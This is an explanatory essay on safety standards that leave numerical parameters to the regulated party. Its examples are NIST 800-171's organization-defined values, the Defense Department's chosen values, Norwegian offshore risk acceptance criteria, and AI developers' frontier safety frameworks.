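# Who sets the thresholds when safety standards leave parameters to the regulated party

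## Rules that name a safeguard and leave its number open

Many safety and security rules require a safeguard but do not fix how strict it must be. The regulated party, the organisation that has to comply, often chooses the number itself, such as how many days, how many tests or how much risk. Rule-makers have used this arrangement in computer security, food safety and chemical handling. Companies that build advanced AI models now use it in policies about their own products.

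*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out security requirements that federal agencies can write into contracts with companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. One requirement is that a company disable any computer account that has been inactive for an "organization-defined time period". The text does not specify a number of days. Unless the agency has set the period, a company complies whether it chooses 30 days or three years.

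STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of the standard's previous version, calls for disabling unused accounts because attackers can take them over without their owners noticing. An abandoned account would stay exposed about 36 times as long under a three-year limit as under a 30-day limit. Real limits vary less, but they do differ. Tenable's *CCI 000795*, a list of automated security checks, includes a NIST setting for Apple computers that disables accounts after 35 days. *AC-2(3): Access Control*, a policy of Tarleton State University in Texas, allows 180 days and exempts student accounts.

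### The five pieces of such a rule

The control is the safeguard itself, such as disabling inactive accounts. The open parameter is a number or choice that the rule requires but does not set, such as how long an account can be inactive before it is disabled. NIST calls this an organization-defined parameter, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) compares it to a blank on a form. The rule also needs a way to measure whether the organisation has complied, a consequence if it has not, and someone to check.

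In NIST's assessment procedure, which myctrl.tools' *A.03.01.01.f.02—Account Management f.02* reproduces, the assessor determines whether the system disables accounts once they have been inactive for the period the organisation chose. NIST explains in its larger catalogue of controls for federal systems that the chosen value becomes part of the control, and that assessors judge the organisation against the completed statement. A company that chose three years and disables accounts on time therefore passes, while one that chose 30 days and takes 40 has a deficiency, even though it gives attackers far less time to use an inactive account.

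Ross and Pillitteri have the company manage a temporary deficiency through a plan of action with milestones and describe a lasting exception in its system security plan. An independent third party or a government-sponsored assessor can carry out the assessment, and NIST lets the customer define its depth and breadth.

Different parties can be responsible for different parts of a rule. Congress, in a 2014 law on federal information security, made NIST responsible for the standards. NIST wrote the control and left the period open. An agency, or several agencies together, may fill in the period for their contractors; if they do not, the contractor must. The Department of Defense has set the period for inactive accounts at 90 days, according to a consultancy's summary, CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*. Two parties can also share control over a single value.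 Under the rules for cloud services in ATO Pathways' *AC-2.3*, the provider defines the period for accounts that belong to devices, and government officials approve it. Asking who sets a threshold (a level that triggers a duty or a prohibition once reached) therefore means asking who proposes it, who can refuse it, and who finds out whether the organisation keeps to it.

### Means, outcomes and plans

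The account rule prescribes an action. Other rules prescribe a result, and some prescribe only that the firm must plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene:

- A technology-based rule prescribes means, such as a particular piece of equipment or a step to follow.
- A performance-based rule prescribes an outcome, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and leaves the means to the firm.
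- A management-based rule prescribes a planning process. The firm must identify its hazards, decide what to do about them, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong.

Food safety is a clear example of management-based regulation. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food processor draws a flow chart of production and looks for hazards at every stage. It identifies the critical control points, the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point it sets a critical limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then decides how and how often to check that the process stays within the limit, and what to do when it doesn't. US regulators publish guides with examples, but the firm chooses the limits.

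Real rules mix these types. NIST's account rule prescribes the means and leaves the organisation to set the number in its planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals leaves more to firms, which must write a plan for using less of the chemicals but need not carry it out. The table shows where the five pieces sit in the three cases.

| Piece | Inactive accounts, US government contractors | Food hazards, US fish processors | Toxic chemicals, Massachusetts firms |
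|---|---|---|---|
| Control | NIST: disable inactive accounts | Food and Drug Administration: control hazards at critical points | State legislature: plan to use less |
| Open parameter | Agency, or else contractor: period of inactivity | Processor: critical limit at each point | Firm: which reductions to aim for |
| Measurement | NIST: do accounts close after the chosen period? | Processor: its own checks, at a frequency it chooses | State: does the plan meet the criteria for plans? |
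| Consequence | Contractor draws up a plan of action | Processor removes the cause and holds back affected food | None for leaving the plan undone |
| Who checks | Third-party or government assessor | Federal inspector | State-authorised planner |

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a management-based rule makes sense when the regulator cannot cheaply measure the outcome, which makes a performance standard hard to enforce, and when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed technology to suit them all. Food processing meets both conditions. Laboratory results on bacteria can arrive after perishable meat has shipped, and the Food and Drug Administration found that even makers of comparable fruit juices differ in ingredients, techniques and plants.

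Whether the rule also needs a penalty for breaking one's own plan depends on what the firm stands to gain. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain *M*, which it learns only after it has planned. Without any rule, the firm plans if the expected gain E(*M*) exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If E(*M*) is below *C* but *M* would be positive, the regulator only has to make the firm plan. The Massachusetts law relies on this, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If E(*M*) is below *C* and *M* is also negative, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the plan. The firm then has a reason to write a plan that costs little to follow, and an open parameter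 makes that easy.

Much therefore depends on whether inspectors can judge the number a firm has chosen as well as its records. Early US experience with food was discouraging. Inspectors visited fish processors about once a year and looked at a single product line, which about half the time was not running that day. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that broke it. Meat and poultry plants had inspectors on site continuously, but these inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Canada requires fish processors to have their plans approved in advance, which gives the regulator a say over the limits before anyone relies on them but requires more staff. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private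 Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that such strategies can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Why rule-makers leave the number open

The reason given in NIST's own documents is that organisations differ. Ross and Pillitteri cite the "diverse nature of their missions", their operating environments and their tolerance for risk. A university whose students are away every summer has grounds to keep unused accounts open longer than a weapons contractor does. Such differences are a good argument against one number for everybody, but a weaker one for allowing any number at all, since it is hard to think of an organisation that needs to keep ordinary staff accounts open through three years of disuse.

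A second reason is that a plant's managers know which machine tends to fail and what a slower production line would cost, while an inspector who visits once a year does not. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to see rules as reasonable, and so to follow them, if they wrote the rules themselves. But they also warn that the hazards only the firm can detect are the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan, particularly if they are expensive to fix.

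Numbers also go out of date. A rule that names today's best technology may hold firms to it after something better exists. A recent example in AI is the compute threshold, which singles out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that better algorithms have made it possible to build high-risk systems with less computation than experts had believed necessary. A fixed figure can therefore miss dangerous small models and catch harmless large ones. This is a reason to let someone revise the number quickly, though that could be an agency as easily as the regulated party.

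The last reason for leaving the number open is that people cannot agree on it. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. For advanced AI, the Frontier Model Forum finds that the data and models of failure needed for such estimates are lacking, and it expects any limit on risk to require difficult discussions about values among many parties. Leaving the number open lets a rule-maker publish the rule without waiting for those discussions to end. The regulated party then decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses the number, usually with fewer people involved.

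### Defaults, ranges, floors and bright lines

Between a blank and a fixed number there are several intermediate designs, and the account rule can illustrate all of them.

A default is a value that applies unless the regulated party chooses another, as in "90 days, unless the organisation sets a different period". The organisation can still choose three years, but somebody has to make that decision, and the rule can require a reason. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance for food processors works roughly this way. A processor that follows it will probably have an acceptable plan, and one that prefers other critical limits must show scientifically that they are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility they formally have.

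A permitted range, such as "between 30 and 90 days", has limits at both ends. Similarly, some entries in NIST's catalogue have the organisation pick from a list instead of writing in its own value. In January 2024, a comment from the office of the Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO, 2024) proposed "a suggested range of acceptable values" in case contractors chose badly. Because the range would only have been a suggestion, it would have worked more like a default.

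A floor is a minimum strictness that the regulated party may exceed but not go below. For inactive accounts, the floor is a maximum number of days, such as "no more than 90 days". This wording allows ten days, which the range in the previous example does not, but it rules out three years. US rules on chemical accidents set a floor for refresher training, which firms must provide "at least every three years, and more often if necessary". The firm must still judge whether more frequent training is necessary.

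A bright-line criterion is a fixed test that is the same for everyone and leaves little to judgement, such as "disable every account that nobody has logged in to for 90 days". This rule specifies both what counts as inactive and how long is too long. By contrast, two competent assessors could apply "disable accounts when their inactivity creates an unacceptable risk" to the same account and reach opposite results. A floor can also be a bright line if it is worded as exactly as the 90-day rule.

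Coglianese and Lazer describe a trade-off in how specific the criteria should be. Vague criteria are hard for inspectors to enforce consistently, and some inspectors may come to read them in the firm's favour, but very specific criteria take away the freedom to adapt that justified the design. A floor is often a reasonable compromise for rules on inactive accounts, because nearly everyone can agree that some periods are too long even if they disagree about the best one.

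### The same design in AI developers' policies

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it will evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, explain that these frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using biological or chemical weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and in this example much depends on what the developer counts as meaningful help. Companies began to publish frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen promised to do so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier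 AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve published policies that METR compared contained capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that companies have set these thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, even as laws in the European Union and California increasingly require such frameworks. In a voluntary framework the developer can control nearly all five pieces, because it names the safeguard, describes the threshold, chooses the test and decides what follows. Outside checks were still weak in early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits and no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Many of the commitments are so vague that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a company has kept them, according to *Evaluating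 AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers.

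## The fill-in-the-blank design in US federal security standards

The rule on inactive accounts comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for the federal government's own computer systems. Many of these controls contain open parameters. NIST derives other standards from the catalogue, including the one for contractors, and many of the open parameters carry over.

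### From the catalogue to the assessor

The control on failed logins, AC-7, has both kinds of blank that NIST uses. The organisation writes its own value in an assignment and picks from a list in a selection. The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7* reproduces the control's text, which requires the organisation to set "a limit of [Assignment: organization-defined number] consecutive invalid logon attempts" and to fill in a second blank with the period over which the system counts them. The selection covers what the system does when a user exceeds the limit: lock the account for a while, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, notify an administrator or do something else. The temporary lock option has a further blank for how long the lock lasts.

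A federal agency rates the harm that a breach of a system would cause as low, moderate or high, and takes NIST's baseline for that level, a ready-made list of controls from the catalogue. The moderate baseline includes AC-7 with its blanks still empty. The agency then adapts the list to its system, which NIST calls tailoring, and fills in the parameters. It records the result in a system security plan, which describes how the system meets each requirement. An assessor then compares the system with the plan.

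As with inactive accounts, the assessor checks only that a value exists and that the system follows it. For the length of a lockout, the assessor determines whether the period "is defined", according to the line reproduced on myctrl.tools, but not whether it is long enough. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) presents parameters as a help to assessors, who had interpreted the vaguer wording of earlier standards in different ways. A completed blank gives every assessor the same thing to check, but little ground for objecting to a weak number.

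In a federal agency, a senior official has to authorise each system before it operates, and can refuse if the plan looks too lax. Ross and Pillitteri left the authorisation control out of the contractors' standard because they class it as mainly the government's responsibility. A weak number set by a contractor may therefore go unchallenged unless the agency reads the contractor's plan and objects.

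Judging a number can also take arithmetic. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-7 Unsuccessful Login Attempts* allows ten failed attempts in ten minutes, while the Defense Department has chosen a limit of five in five minutes for its contractors. Both limits let a patient attacker make one guess a minute, or 1,440 a day, because AC-7 calls for a response only when a user exceeds the limit. Some of the product settings in ATO Pathways' *Account Lockouts Must Be Logged* allow three attempts in 15 minutes, or 288 a day. An assessor who checks only that the values exist and that the system enforces them would pass all three. The strictest setting is not always the best, because anyone can shut out the real user by failing logins on purpose. NIST's discussion of the control, in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, explains that most lockouts are temporary because they could otherwise cause a denial of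 service.

### How the contractors' blanks became explicit

Defense Department contracts, except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, include a clause that requires companies handling controlled unclassified information to follow Special Publication 800-171, the contractors' standard (Nagel and Desai, 2025, *DoD Publishes Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3*).

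Revision 2 of the standard, from 2020, mostly named safeguards without setting numbers. Its entire requirement on failed logins was "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts". The contractor had to choose the limit and write it down, and in some cases the assessment procedure already treated the choice as a parameter. For malicious code scans, for example, the assessor checked whether the contractor had defined a frequency and then whether it scanned that often. The compliance vendor Etactics (2023) counted 56 parameters in a late draft of Revision 3 and found that 26 matched something assessors were already checking.

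Revision 3, which NIST published in May 2024, put the blanks into the requirements themselves. NIST explained that some organisations had liked the old wording, but others found it so broad that assessors disagreed about what satisfied it. NIST also wanted agencies to have the same flexibility with contractors that they have with their own systems. The appendix to Revision 3 lists 80 parameters, and the count is slightly higher with the blanks inside selections included. Of these 80, 28 are frequencies, such as how often to repeat training or review a policy. Others are time limits, types of event to record, or the people who may hold powerful accounts.

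The drafts differed on who should fill these blanks. The first, in May 2023, let "federal organizations" specify the values. AIA and NDIA (2023), two associations of defence contractors, quote the passage in their comments. The second draft, in November, added contractors and removed some parameters, a few of which returned in the final version, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*. The wording was still unclear to the FFRDC/UARC Security Council, a group of government-sponsored research centres, which asked in its *Comment Template for Final Public Draft NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3* (2024) whether a contractor could really establish its own values.

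In the final version, the contractor can set a value itself, and must do so when no agency has set one. An agency that does not want to specify a value can still give the contractor guidance on choosing one.

### Uniform numbers or tailored ones

Defense Department officials took both sides of a dispute about this arrangement in the public comments on the drafts. The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme checks whether contractors meet the standard. Mason (2023), in *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, wrote on behalf of the programme's office that the parameters made the text "neither a standard nor scalable". A contractor with 1,000 contracts might have to satisfy 1,000 sets of values, many of them on a single network. Following the strictest value each time would not reliably solve the problem, because the company would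 need full-time staff to keep track and an agency could still insist on its own exact number.

Mason asked NIST to replace every parameter with standard wording and suggested marking the places where an agency might ask for more, which would in effect make the standard values minimums. For failed logins, Mason proposed three attempts in ten minutes followed by a 30-minute lockout, and called this the industry standard. Mason also objected to leaving open how long a contractor may take to respond when its activity log stops working, because an attacker who had disabled the log could continue unseen until the contractor responded.

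Others shared the worry about conflicting values. Smith (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the same draft, expected an "unreasonable burden" on contractors. EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for information technology in higher education, welcomed the second draft's smaller number of parameters, but its members complained that the cuts had made the contractors' standard diverge from the 800-53 catalogue, which NIST had set out to match.

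In January 2024 Guissanie, a colleague of Mason's, argued instead in *Comment Template for Final Public Draft NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3* that contractors should assign the values, because they own the systems and agencies do not know how those systems work. The government also expected to issue some 100,000 contracts a year that require the standard, and its contracting officers could not fill in dozens of blanks for each. Guissanie thought that agencies could sensibly set only a few simple parameters, such as the frequency of a review. To guard against poor choices, NIST could publish the range of acceptable values mentioned earlier, and agencies could read a contractor's security plan and raise any concerns. In further comments in the same file, Mason called the blanks for failed logins "a black hole" and again asked for fixed numbers.

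Mason and Guissanie agreed that setting values contract by contract would be unworkable, but they wanted different kinds of consistency. Guissanie's proposal gives each company one set of values for all its customers, so two companies that hold the same drawings may protect them quite differently. Mason's holds every company to the same minimum, but the people who choose it have not seen any of the companies' systems. Ross and Pillitteri assume that the information has the same value wherever it is held and that safeguards for it are consistent, which favours Mason's proposal. An agency that sends one file to two companies has little reason to accept a lower minimum from one of them.

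NIST adopted neither proposal. It kept the parameters, published no acceptable ranges and gave agencies the first chance to fill them in. An agency could still avoid the problem Mason described by choosing one set of values for all its contracts.

### The Defense Department's values

The Defense Department set its values in an April 2025 memorandum. According to CompliancePoint, it first consulted its own offices, other agencies, experts at research centres and, "where appropriate", industry. ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171 R2 to R3 Transition Guide* (2025) reproduces the values, which include fixed numbers, minimums or maximums, and written guidance.

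| Kind of value | Safeguard | The department's value | What the contractor still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Counting failed logins | A five-minute window | Nothing about the window |
| Fixed number | Repairing vulnerabilities | 30 days for high risk, 90 for moderate, 180 for low | Whether to act sooner |
| One-sided range | Disabling inactive accounts | At most 90 days | Any shorter period |
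| One-sided range | Limiting failed logins | At most five | Any lower number |
| One-sided range | Password length | At least 16 characters | Any greater length |
| Guidance | Use of outside systems | Terms must cover permitted applications and the most sensitive data allowed | The terms themselves |
| Guidance | Managing encryption keys | A policy in line with the latest guidance | Most of the policy |

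Most of the numbers are minimum requirements that a contractor can exceed. Even the repair deadlines work this way, since a contractor can always fix a flaw early. Crowell & Moring's *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard* (2025) gives 24 hours as the limit for inactive accounts, but ComplianceForge's table and CompliancePoint's summary both give it as the deadline for telling account managers that someone has left or no longer needs access.

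The memorandum also bears on Guissanie's claim that agencies could fill in only a few of the blanks. The department found numbers for many of them. It filled at least 17 of the 28 frequencies with "at least every 12 months", a choice that required no knowledge of any contractor's network. Guissanie's claim holds up better where the right answer depends on the network. The department offered only guidance on which network connections to block. For the people who may hold powerful accounts, it wrote "only defined and authorized personnel or administrative roles", which leaves the contractor to decide who qualifies. A central authority can apparently set deadlines and frequencies for thousands of companies fairly easily, but has much more trouble with choices that depend on how a particular system works.

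One of the department's values restored a rule that NIST had dropped. Revision 2 required contractors to protect the information with encryption approved by the government's validation programme. Revision 3 left the type of encryption blank and only recommended the approved kind. Guissanie had asked why, since NIST's stated position was that unapproved encryption gives no protection. The department's value applies only to its own contractors. If another agency leaves the blank empty, its contractors can choose their own encryption, so here the open parameter removed a minimum that had applied to everyone.

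Nagel and Desai expect the values to prevent "hodgepodge implementation". The values probably will do that within the Defense Department once they take effect. They do not bind other agencies, so a company that also works for the Department of Energy could still face a second set.

### Baselines with the values already filled in

Other parts of the government had been filling in NIST's blanks for years. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, covers cloud services that agencies buy, and its baselines supply values for many 800-53 parameters. FedRAMP fixes some of these values, and the provider proposes others, such as the period for device accounts described earlier. Etactics found that the moderate FedRAMP baseline could fill 23 of the 56 parameters in the 2023 draft for contractors, which would have left 33 for someone to decide.

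NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. These systems have their own baselines in Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which also assigns parameter values. The Defense Department similarly sets values in its instructions for assessors. *CCI CA*, a copy of those instructions, says that an organisation must define how often it reviews its policy on security assessments, but a note adds that the department has already defined this as every five years, so the organisation has no number to choose. The instructions also fill in a blank for personnel with "all personnel".

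Filled-in values sometimes differ, even within one department. The 2025 memorandum requires contractors to review their security policies at least every 12 months, while the interval in the assessors' instructions is five years. The settings on ATO Pathways allow three failed logins on a server for managing devices and up to ten on an iPhone. Some of these differences may be historical accidents, but a phone and a server could well need different limits. The authority that writes the rule can itself set a separate value for each class of system. This addresses part of the argument for tailoring without leaving the choice to each organisation, although somebody has to maintain the list of values.

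### The position in late 2026

The Defense Department's new values did not yet bind its contractors in late 2026. The contract clause originally required whichever version of the standard was in force when the department invited bids, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts as soon as NIST published it. In May 2024, days before publication, the department changed the clause to name Revision 2. It said it wanted to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition".

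The certification programme also uses the older text. DoD's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025) ties Level 2 to Revision 2 and its 110 requirements. The first phase of enforcement began on that basis on 10 November 2025, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*, and Revision 2 still applied in September 2026. A contractor could therefore still choose its own limit for failed logins more than a year after the department had settled on five. The department could make its values binding in the meantime by writing them into individual contracts, but this would bring back some of the variation that Mason wanted to avoid.

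NIST has a further standard, Special Publication 800-172, for information that needs protection from skilled and persistent attackers. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026. Its requirements aim to make a system harder to penetrate, limit the damage if an attacker gets in, and keep the system working under attack. Agencies choose which requirements to put into a contract and can also set the values of the parameters that some of them contain. Level 3, the top tier of the department's certification programme, uses a selection from an earlier edition, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, so it also lags behind NIST's current text.

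NIST is now extending the design to AI. In 2025 it began work on control overlays for AI systems, which are sets of 800-53 controls adapted to particular uses. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, records that the project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The planned overlays cover generative and predictive models, AI agents, and the security of AI developers, including how they protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

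An overlay can set values for open parameters, but NIST had barely begun to do so by early December 2026. The newest document on the project's page was still an outline from January (NIST, 2026), which lists 11 sample controls for predictive AI. NIST planned to give advice on parameters for only one of them, on vulnerability scanning, and to add only explanation to the other ten. The values would be recommendations, and the organisation using the AI system would apply the controls as needed, so the values would be defaults rather than minimums. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

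## Why a company's own risk limit can differ from society's

A defence contractor that sets a lax limit on failed logins saves itself some trouble, but much of the harm from a break-in falls on the government whose files it holds. A similar problem arises in offshore oil, where an accident can kill everyone on a platform. Since 1991, Norway has required oil companies to set their own limits on such risks. Norwegian researchers disagree about whether these limits, or any fixed limits, protect the public.

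### How Norway came to ask companies for limits

Until 1980, several Norwegian agencies regulated the offshore industry through detailed, uncoordinated rules. In *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*, an evaluation for the country's petroleum safety regulator, Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) describe these rules as partly inconsistent, laborious to enforce and an obstacle to new technology. The rules also gave some people the impression that the state had become responsible for safety. In 1980 the floating accommodation platform Alexander Kielland lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. A 1985 reform replaced many detailed rules with goals and made the companies responsible for meeting them. The main responsibility fell to the operator, the company that runs an oil field from day to day.

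The state set the first numerical limits. In 1981 the regulator of the time issued guidelines on the loss of main safety functions, such as escape routes that stay passable during a fire. The yearly probability of such a loss had to be below 1 in 10,000 for each of nine types of accident, and below 1 in 1,000 in total. A platform at the total limit would have about a 3% chance of such a loss over 30 years.

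The 1991 regulation told operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria, which are stated levels of risk above which an activity may not go ahead without further measures. Operators now need criteria for the people on board, main safety functions, acute pollution and harm to third parties. The regulator still fixes the 1 in 10,000 limit for main safety functions, but operators set most of the others. They must also reduce risk below the limits as far as possible.

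Most operators limit expected worker deaths to fewer than 10 per 100 million hours of exposure, a criterion that has not changed for many years. Someone who spends 2,920 hours a year on a platform at that limit has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of dying in an accident each year.

### The incentive argument

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, conclude that criteria written by industry will not in general serve society as a whole. They argue that the authorities should write any criteria a country uses, but not that criteria are necessary.

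This argument is based on expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The best option has the highest total. An operator considering extra fire protection would compare its cost with the expected reduction in losses.

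Under this theory, a fixed limit either changes nothing, because the operator's preferred option already meets it, or forces the operator to take an option that it considers worse. *On the rationality of using risk acceptance criteria* (Abrahamsen, 2011) had already used the theory to question such limits, from the viewpoint of both the firm and society. An operator that writes its own limit has no reason to choose one that would restrict it. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore call weak criteria the right choice from a business perspective, and they know of few or no operators that have used their own criteria to drive continuous improvement.

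An operator also tends to spend less on safety than society would want because it bears only part of the loss from an accident. An oil spill can ruin a fishery that the operator does not own, and a fatal accident harms families who had no part in its decisions. Economists call such effects negative externalities. A risk limit can correct the underspending if the people who write it count all the losses.

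The usual defence of company-written limits is the internal control principle, which makes whoever runs a hazardous activity fully responsible for identifying and controlling its hazards. Heide (2024), in *Revidert NORSOK Z-013 Risiko- og beredskapsvurdering*, a presentation by an official of the regulator, adds that the freedom to choose solutions reinforces this responsibility. The rules from before 1980 show why that freedom matters. The principle is a good reason to let the operator choose its valves and fire walls, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how great a risk of death is acceptable, because an operator can be fully responsible for meeting a limit that somebody else wrote. Norwegian operators already have this responsibility for main safety functions.

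The argument also depends on an authority that represents the people who bear the harm. Abrahamsen and colleagues doubt that such an authority would be very strict. It must weigh safety against other aims, and it will avoid ambitious limits if it cannot foresee their consequences, so its limits may also be fairly weak.

### A worked illustration

The gap between a company's risk limit and society's depends on how much of the harm the company bears. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. A company chooses how much safety effort *x* to make, which costs *a·x* and leaves an expected harm of *H*·exp(−*x*). Each further unit of effort therefore costs the same but removes less harm than the one before. The company bears a share *f* of the harm, and other people bear the rest.

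The company chooses the effort *x* that minimises its own total cost, *a·x* + *f·H*·exp(−*x*), where *a* is the cost of a unit of effort, *H* is the expected harm with no effort, and *f* is the share of the harm the company bears. It stops when one more unit of effort would cost as much as it saves the company, at *a* = *f·H*·exp(−*x*), which leaves an expected harm of *a*/*f*. Society would count all of the harm and stop when the remaining harm is *a*. With *H* = 1,000, *a* = 10 and *f* = 0.1, the company leaves an expected harm of 100, while society would leave 10.

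| Share of harm the company bears (*f*) | Safety spending | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 100 | 123 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 40 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 20 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 10 | 56 |

Going from the first row to the last would leave the company 14 worse off, counting its spending and its share of the harm, and everyone else 81 better off. About three-quarters of the benefit to society comes from raising the company's share of the harm from 0.1 to 0.25. The case for not letting the company set its own limit is therefore strong when it bears a tenth of the harm and quite weak when it bears half.

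Suppose the company with a share of 0.1 has to write a limit on expected harm. Any limit of 100 or more would leave its operations unchanged. It could write 150, operate at 100 and show every year that it is comfortably within its limit. The written limit has no effect on the company's safety, which depends on *a* and *f*. A company with a weak limit can therefore be safer than its limit suggests, and Abrahamsen and colleagues stress that operators with weak criteria may still care about safety.

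Operators know their own platforms better than any authority does, and an authority could easily set the wrong limit. But in the illustration, an authority could make a large error in either direction and still improve on the company's own choice, which results in a total cost of 123. A limit of 50, five times too loose, would reduce the total to 80, and a limit of 1, ten times too strict, would reduce it to 70. This result assumes that the price of effort never rises. On a real platform, the last improvements may require rebuilding it, and an overly strict limit could then do more harm than good. For example, Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how a very strict reliability requirement for one safety system can use up the money for other safety measures.

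### What raises or lowers the company's share

Liability raises *f* directly, because the company has to compensate the people it harms. This effect weakens once the damages exceed what the company owns. If an accident does harm worth 1,000 and the company has 200, it can pay for at most a fifth of the harm, whatever a court orders.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken an operator's incentive to prevent accidents. An insurer that inspects platforms and charges careless operators more makes them pay for their risk in advance. If the premium does not depend on how safe the platform is, the insurer takes over the loss and the operator has less reason to prevent it. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) list insurance cover and tax effects among the features of a company's view of costs and benefits. From that view, few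 or no safety measures tend to look worthwhile. A calculation for society as a whole leaves out insurance and tax and counts a wider range of costs and benefits.

Reputation also matters, since a company may lose partners, staff or future licences after a serious accident even if no court orders it to pay. Companies may also fear stricter rules. The Alexander Kielland accident led to a new system of regulation for every company in Norway, and the 1988 fire on the British platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, also affected regulation there. A company that expects such a reaction will count it as part of the cost of an accident, but not in full, because much of the burden of the new rules would fall on its competitors. Competition, including between AI developers, can weaken all these pressures if the more careful company has higher costs and customers cannot see what they get in return.

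### How companies use the limits

Norwegian practice fits the prediction that a company's own limits will rarely restrict it. The regulator told the evaluators that many risk analyses are done to compare a platform with its criteria, even though everyone knows in advance that the results will be well within them. Abrahamsen and colleagues found that the operators' criteria for workers' safety formally apply during design but have very little influence, often because operators have set them so generously.

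The regulator's own limit for main safety functions has more effect. Platform designers may be under pressure to finish the project cheaply, at the expense of the platform's later operation. According to the evaluators, some designers cite the limit to argue for sturdier solutions, because a later explosion analysis might otherwise come out above 1 in 10,000. This partly supports Abrahamsen and Aven, since the two kinds of limit apply to the same platforms. However, the evidence comes from the evaluators' professional experience rather than measurements, and a limit on structures and escape routes may simply be easier for a designer to act on than one on average deaths.

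Even when the regulator sets the limit, much depends on the people who calculate the risk. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed. An analyst takes a leak frequency for one riser from historical data and multiplies it by the number of risers. Suppose six risers give a result just below 1 in 10,000 and seven give one just above it. The platform with seven then needs fire protection for its risers and the one with six does not. The analyst's assumptions thus determine whether the company accepts a fire that could stop some people from reaching the lifeboats, and the manager may never consider that question.

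The evaluators add that people disagree about what counts as a main safety function and about what a probability of 1 in 10,000 means. Two competent analysts could therefore reach different answers when applying the limit, even though it looks like a clear pass-or-fail test. A company that does the analysis itself can take advantage of this, as some banks did when they underreported risks they had measured with their own models.

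Consultants often deliver their risk analyses after the operator has made the important design decisions, so the analyses can only confirm that the platform meets the limit. Some projects now include risk analysts in the design team, and both the analysts and the project managers report that this makes the analysis more useful.

Røed, one of the evaluators, had earlier studied the investigations of 16 incidents on the Norwegian continental shelf between 2008 and 2015, in which 53 safety barriers failed. For 39 of these failures, the risk assessment had identified the possible failure, and the people involved had judged the risk low enough to continue. This suggests that most of the failures came from decisions to accept a known risk, so the level of risk that people accept matters in practice. The study does not show that their judgement was generally too lax, because it leaves out the occasions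 when people accepted a similar risk and nothing happened.

### Whether to have fixed limits at all

Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, proposed a system without preset limits, in which an operator would judge each safety measure by its cost-effectiveness, broadly defined. Their conclusion is compatible with the later one by Abrahamsen and Aven, which only concerns who should set the limits if there are any.

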